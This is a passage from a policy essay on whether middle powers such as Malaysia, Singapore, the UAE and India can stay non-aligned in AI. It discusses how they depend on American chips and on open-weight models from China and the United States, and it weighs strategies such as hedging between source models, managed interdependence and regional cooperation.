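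Commentators disagree about how far Beijing will restrict open models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), written two weeks before the draft, predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October 2026) described the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse.

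The last of these readings fits the draft best, because a government that had decided to end open releases would not need a simplified procedure. But the power to refuse matters even if officials seldom use it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register listed technologies in advance, although no final list has taken effect.

American chip controls could reduce the supply of Chinese weights too. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. If it works, Alibaba and Moonshot will have less computing power to train the models that Singapore downloads for free.

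### Where else open weights could come from

Like Chinese developers, Meta is growing more cautious, and it has kept its newest model, Muse Spark, closed. In July 2026 it nevertheless joined Nvidia, Palantir and others in signing a letter that warned US policymakers against "premature restrictions" on open weights, which the companies said would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Signing did not commit Meta to publishing any weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software that underlies much of the internet. Most of the signatories stand to gain from open models, especially Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on.

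Other suppliers have appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for web-interface coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In late October, the French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

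Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was about six. By this rough measure, a country that had to replace Chinese weights with American ones would fall back about three months. That setback would be small for a welfare chatbot but larger for a team defending a power grid against the newest attack tools.

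The estimate covers only the strongest model from each country, and national adapters rarely use those. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, and Mistral Large 4 takes up 2 terabytes. The Qwen model behind SEA-LION 4.5 takes up 54 gigabytes, about a hundredth as much as Kimi K3. AI Singapore could not adapt Kimi K3 on the hardware it uses for Qwen, and few ministries could afford to run the result. A large open model could still teach a small one through the distillation AI Singapore already uses, but adapters would still need a small model to train. The four countries therefore depend more on Alibaba, Google and Mistral continuing to publish models of around 30 billion parameters than on who has the largest model.

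The UAE's own model, K2-V2, is a partial answer to this. It has 70 billion parameters, a practical size for adaptation, and other countries could adapt it too, although it is now a year old. No foreign government can stop the next version by withholding weights, but that version will need American chips.

### Whether Washington might restrict Chinese weights

American rules could also cut off an adapter's access to Chinese source models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes speculation that the US would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, because American companies accused them of copying closed models through large-scale distillation. As of mid-October, the US had not done so and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases of Chinese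 models, while companies added technical defences against distillation.

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Like CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, the bill seems aimed more at persuading other countries than at cutting them off.

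Adding Alibaba to the US Entity List would not directly stop Singapore from using Qwen, because the list restricts what others supply to a company, not what they download from it. A listing could slow development of the next Qwen model by making it harder for Alibaba to buy chips and cloud services. US government purchasing bans could do more in practice to discourage the use of Qwen. A Singaporean company that hoped to sell software to the US government would have good reason to choose the Gemma version of SEA-LION over the Qwen versions, which is one practical benefit of maintaining both.

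Washington could put more pressure on countries that adapt open-weight models by attaching conditions to chip exports. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists concerns which models run on the chips, so a Malaysian buyer with a licence may run DeepSeek on Nvidia hardware. If a future licence required American models, Malaysia, which now gets chips from the United States and models from China, would depend on Washington for both.

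### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The clearest case of withholding so far involved closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

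For other governments, the way Washington did this was as troubling as the interruption. Anthropic's foreign customers had broken no rule and had no way to appeal. Governments designed export controls for goods crossing a border, but the episode showed that these controls can also cut off a service people abroad are already using. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework as late as November, so a foreign ministry cannot easily judge which models it might lose next.

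The November chip rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, which had covered only the closed weights of very large models. The removal should offer little reassurance, because in June the Commerce Department had found other grounds for restricting exports.

If Washington ordered a similar withdrawal of the OpenAI technology behind Singapore's Chat.Gov.SG, an agency with a tested SEA-LION version on its own servers could switch within hours, though citizens would get somewhat worse answers. An agency that had only downloaded the weights would still need to connect its documents, check the answers in four official languages and find enough chips, which might take longer than 19 days.

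An open model would have been a poorer substitute for the withdrawn models' strongest abilities, including cybersecurity. The timing also made Chinese weights look more dependable than they were. Kimi K3 came out two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, but China's commerce ministry had already discussed keeping such models in China. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes the contradiction of Xi offering to help other countries develop AI while his officials considered limiting their access to the best of it.

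### The four countries' positions

India and the UAE are less exposed than Malaysia and Singapore on both chips and source models. The UAE gained access to chips through its alliance with Washington, while India has stayed off the list of suspected diversion routes. Singapore has the widest choice of source models but still needs a licence to import the chips to run them.

| Country | Advanced American chips, December 2026 | Source models | Cloud and hosted services | Legal commitments |
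|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Licence needed, except for buyers based in the US | DeepSeek for NurAI, reportedly; none for ILMU, according to its makers | Large American data centres, exempt from the new licence | Trade agreement of October 2025 with export-control clauses, of doubtful status |
| Singapore | Licence needed, with the same exception | Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and Apertus | Google's cloud for some training, OpenAI for a government chatbot | Free trade agreement in force since 2004, with a security exception |
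| UAE | No licence for the government and approved companies; G42 has to become American | Its own K2-V2, in place of Qwen | G42's data centres and the planned Stargate site | Trusted-partner status that Washington can change alone |
| India | Not among the five countries that need the new licence | Its own for Sarvam 105B and Param2; Mistral earlier | Chips subsidised through the IndiaAI Mission | Joint statement of February 2026 that promises more chip trade but guarantees none |

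## Whether non-alignment is workable

Non-alignment in AI would be workable if a country could switch suppliers at a bearable cost or refuse a political demand from either superpower, and keep essential services running while doing so. This is a much lower standard than self-sufficiency. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls only for enough capacity, portability, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

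A country can have one of these abilities without the others. Singapore can change source models fairly easily, but that would not help it refuse an American demand backed by a threat to its chip supply. The UAE has the best access to chips of the four countries, but also the most to lose by offending the government that grants that access. An Indian welfare office that runs an adapted model on its own servers could keep using it during a dispute with either superpower, even if India lost access to better models.

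Refusing political demands may soon get harder. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that Washington was preparing to exclude countries from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. The American coalition, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. Singapore, the UAE and India had signed its declaration by February 2026. China's coalition is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which 29 countries founded in July. Kazakhstan joined both coalitions. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia among the founders of the Chinese one, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil.

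According to Brookings, the State Department's draft letter says that members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter does not name China, so Washington could also use it against a joint project of middle powers that did not involve China. Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send it. A draft is weak evidence of policy, but if Washington enforced this one, Singapore and Indonesia, which cooperate on SEA-LION, would be in rival camps.

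Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls middle powers in this position "technological swing states" and studies how they use strategic ambiguity. An exclusive membership rule would remove much of that ambiguity. The pressure from the superpowers will depend partly on what they think they are competing for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government that expects AI to decide wars will keep its best systems from third countries. China isn't offering independence either. Wang, in *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, reports that a Chinese academic has urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers while Trump is in office.

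### Managed interdependence and alignment

Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own capacity in selected fields and finds like-minded partners for the rest. The main example is a deal from the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where G42 and MBZUAI from the UAE and the American company Cerebras agreed to build a supercomputer in India. They formalized the deal in May. The project uses Emirati money and American chips, but the supercomputer is governed by Indian rules, which require the data to stay in the country.

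The machine's planned speed is 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), about the same as 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If it ran at 40% of that speed, it could repeat AI Singapore's continued pretraining of Qwen in under two hours and Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen3-32B in about 25 days. India could therefore use it to train mid-sized models from scratch.

The arrangement's weakness is that both partners depend on the United States. American companies supplied all 38,000 chips that the IndiaAI Mission had in early 2026, so the deal gives India another investor but no other source of chips. G42 plans to build, own and operate such facilities for governments around the world, with India as its first customer. If G42 becomes an American company, as Washington reportedly requires in return for unlimited chips, it will be subject to American law.

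Joshi treats the UAE as evidence that a country can avoid depending on either superpower, while Chatham House treats it as the best example of deliberate alignment with one. On chips, Chatham House's reading fits the history better. The UAE first drew on both American and Chinese expertise. After the Biden administration restricted exports to it in 2023, it cut back on Chinese technology and brought its security standards closer to America's. Its AI spending, reportedly $148 billion since the start of 2024, has helped it get better terms, but it still has to get them from Washington.

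Alignment gives a country advanced technology quickly and spares it the work of making several suppliers' systems compatible. Chatham House advises aligned countries to put the terms in writing, including when the partner may suspend access, and to keep enough engineers at home to leave if the terms get worse. The UAE has done better at building expertise than at securing terms, since it can train its own models but gets its chips under a regulation that Washington can change alone. Forethought, a research group, proposes a more ambitious bargain in which rich democracies help the United States beat China and get continued access to the best AI in return. Forethought concedes that it is hard to say what these countries could do if Washington later refused access.

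### Specialising and acting together

A country that makes something the AI industry cannot do without is better placed to respond if it is refused access to models or computing. Chatham House gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Chatham House suggests trading such a speciality for guaranteed access, and screening foreign takeovers to keep it in the country. Britain, by contrast, let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million.

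None of the four countries has anything as hard to replace as ASML. The UAE has energy and capital, India has data and a huge market, and Malaysia packages and tests chips. Singapore is a neutral base where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei. The Atlas Institute (2025) thinks other countries cannot fully copy this position. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once. If Malaysia threatened to stop packaging chips, its customers would have a strong reason to move the work elsewhere.

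Brookings proposes that middle powers share large training runs, computing, datasets and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications and language. The proposal concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other settings where buyers care which country's law applies to the supplier. It relies on governments more as customers than as investors. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public funding offered for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

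This plan's core members would be Europe, Japan and South Korea. Of the four countries, India is a possible later member, but the plan doesn't mention Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE joining. Brookings also admits that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly supply only tens of billions. Even Noetra, the Japanese project the plan would build on, will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American export rules.

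### Preparing for several futures

The right strategy depends on how AI develops. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues, describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. The last column of the table shows what each scenario means for countries that adapt open-weight models.

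| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What it would mean for adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adapted models are good enough for most work, and the gains go to whoever uses them well |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Good source models are available but soon outdated, so adapters must keep switching and retesting |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Adapted models handle routine work, and governments bargain for access to the best |
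| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Adapted models fall steadily further behind systems that Washington controls |

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a strong position in the supply chain helps in almost every scenario, and helps most in the dangerous ones. This finding is useful to the Netherlands, which has such a position, but less useful to a country that would need years to build one. Preparing for every scenario also costs money, and a small country that spends a little on each strategy may end up with none that works.

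Current signs are mixed. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model lags by three months, which suggests a small gap, but American and Chinese officials have discussed or imposed limits on who may use the best systems. A government could track the gap on its own tasks and in its own languages, and if the gap grew, shift money from adaptation to negotiating access.

### The case against national models

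Some critics think governments should stop building models and concentrate on using them. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in bringing frontier AI into their governments and economies. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, warns that a government with a weak national model will be tempted to protect it. Officials would first require public bodies to buy the model, then put up barriers to foreign competitors. Companies that had to use worse AI would become less competitive and need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later opened them successfully, but Leicht points out that they were growing faster than the rest of the world, unlike many ageing middle powers today. His warning therefore fits Europe better than India, which is young and growing fast.

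People may also ignore a national model. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of the business market for models sold through APIs. They also describe a legal chatbot that New York City built for over $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest that governments focus on work that commercial companies neglect, and stress that neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires anyone to use its national model.

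The charge of waste is strongest against models that a country trains from scratch and then supports through purchasing rules. Adapting an open-weight model costs far less and leaves officials free to use foreign services as well, so the charge is weaker there.

Procurement might achieve some of the same aims without a national model. Chatham House recommends that governments buy only systems that work with several suppliers' products, so they can change providers later. A ministry could also require safety results in Malay or Hindi before signing a contract. Such rules cost little, but a supplier can more easily give up sales in Malaysia than in the EU. Brookings dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

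Leicht proposes that middle powers offer sites, electricity or money for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. He thinks Washington would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power already in use. Malaysia's experience casts some doubt on this, since it hosts large American data centres and Washington still put it on the November list of countries that need chip licences. Leicht could reply that Malaysia never made access a condition of hosting them, and that the UAE, which bargained harder, did better.

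### If Washington closed the best models to foreigners

If frontier models became far more capable and the United States stopped all foreign use of them, an adapted model could still translate documents or explain a welfare scheme as well as it does now. But Leicht argues that some work has no fixed standard of "good enough". In cybersecurity and financial trading, the standard depends on the opponent's AI. The defences of a bank in Kuala Lumpur could become inadequate because attackers' AI had improved, even if the bank's own system had not changed.

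India's supercomputer would keep running under managed interdependence, but the models on it would fall behind. Aligned countries would probably get exceptions first, though recent experience is discouraging. Leicht reports that when Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list of approved users included no firm or government outside the United States. According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, the company later extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, but less than two weeks afterwards the US government issued a temporary order to cut off all foreigners, including those from allied countries.

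Specialisation would be most reliable for a country whose products the American developers still needed. Importing frontier AI, which Leicht prefers, would fail completely if the access deals broke down.

A coalition could try to build its own frontier model, but it would be starting late. Noetra plans its first major model for around fiscal year 2028, and the EU does not expect its first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else. The coalition would also have to buy many of its chips from the country that had just shut it out.

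In this scenario, none of the strategies would let Malaysia, Singapore, India or the UAE keep using frontier AI against Washington's wishes. Adapted and home-built models would become more valuable because officials would have nothing better, but these models would protect only a minimum level of service. Having one ready would therefore be useful, but there is little reason to expect it to replace frontier AI in a country's cyber defences.

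### Changing source models as a hedge

Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence. AI Singapore reduces that dependence by changing suppliers. According to Lu and colleagues, some of whom work there, the team trained its first models from scratch partly because the original Llama licence barred commercial use. They say it later switched to adapting open models because licences had improved and it lacked enough legally usable text to keep up by pretraining alone. The team increased the model's size to 70 billion parameters for the third generation, then reduced it to 27 billion for the fourth because users in the region wanted a model they could afford to run.

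The computing for each change is fairly cheap. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 GPU-hours, or about $230,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, not counting trial runs. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which would bring the total to between about $270,000 and $910,000.

Redoing the value tuning and safety testing is harder. AI Singapore can train the new model on the same example answers and preference pairs, but the result may differ. Hawkins and colleagues found that the same harmless training made some models refuse less and others more, so developers can't rely on an earlier model's safety results when they replace it. Testers also have to look for different political content after a switch from Gemma to Qwen. Companies such as GoTo that build on SEA-LION have to repeat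 their own training and tests to use the new version.

Commercial developers often replace or retire models within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues. A builder that tried to keep pace would have to retrain and retest its adaptation every year, and would be tempted to skip the tests. AI Singapore has already left safety training for version 4.5 of its SEA-LION model to users.

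Keeping a second version ready works like insurance. It is worth paying for if

p × L > c

where p is the yearly chance of losing the main supplier, L is the loss that the second version would prevent, and c is what it costs per year to maintain and test. If c were $1 million and p were 10%, L would have to be more than $10 million. For a rented service, L can be large because the service stops at once. For an open-weight model it is smaller, because the downloaded copy keeps working and only gradually becomes outdated. So an adapted model is good insurance against losing a service such as OpenAI's, whereas a second source model mainly insures against falling behind.

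AI Singapore's large source models come from both American and Chinese companies, but this mix would not protect it if both governments restricted open weights in the same year. Switzerland's Apertus and the UAE's K2-V2 are less capable but offer better protection against that risk.

Maintaining two versions makes auditing easier. If the Gemma and Qwen versions of SEA-LION were trained on similar regional text but answer a question about Taiwan differently, the source models are the obvious place to look for the cause.

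### What middle powers could share

Countries could each do less of this work if they shared it. Text, pretraining and tests for dangerous requests are fairly easy to share. Preference pairs about royalty, caste or religious law are harder, since Malaysia and Singapore would want different answers even in the same language.

Regional text is the best place for countries to start cooperating, because languages cross borders and the text stays useful whichever source model a country chooses. Malaysia and Singapore both need Malay text, and both could use Tamil text from India. Lu and colleagues report that Thailand and Indonesia already help to collect data and train versions of SEA-LION. Some of the material is expensive to gather. Collectors had to interview people in person about rural farming and the lives of migrant workers, because that information was not online. Copyright owners also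 raised their prices after prominent lawsuits, and countries buying together might get a better deal.

A joint source model would be affordable if the partners did not aim for the frontier. Lu and colleagues put the cost of the final training run for Olmo 3.1, an open American model with 32 billion parameters, at about $2.75 million. Even at four times that amount, the computing would cost about $11 million, roughly a fifth of the budget for Singapore's programme. The result would probably be weaker than Qwen, since Olmo learned from 6.1 trillion tokens and Qwen3 from 36 trillion. But the partners would know what was in it, and neither superpower could stop the next version by withholding weights. Experienced engineers would be harder to find than the money. Frontier models would be far more expensive. In an interview presented by Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies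 would need about $500 billion over four years to build them together.

Shared testing could begin soonest because safety institutes already run joint exercises. But governments would have to let other countries test their national models and publish the scores, which they have so far avoided.

The four countries have agreed on little of this since the New Delhi summit. Their clearest joint project is the Indian supercomputer, which provides computing power but no common text, model or tests. Governments have been quicker to join coalitions led by a superpower. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, although France initially objected. Brookings observes that countries tend to go along with Washington's framework when they have not built their own.

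Brookings explains the problem by comparing two European projects. The Airbus project had a company responsible for delivering aircraft, its own finances and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. A regional language model could fail in the same way if ten governments endorsed it but none had to finish it or use it. Governments also compete over who will host the computers and get the jobs.

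Stanford's memo adds that Washington might see an independent group as a security threat and offer prospective members separate deals to keep it from forming. The UAE already has a separate deal on chips and would have little reason to risk those chips for a joint model with Malaysia.
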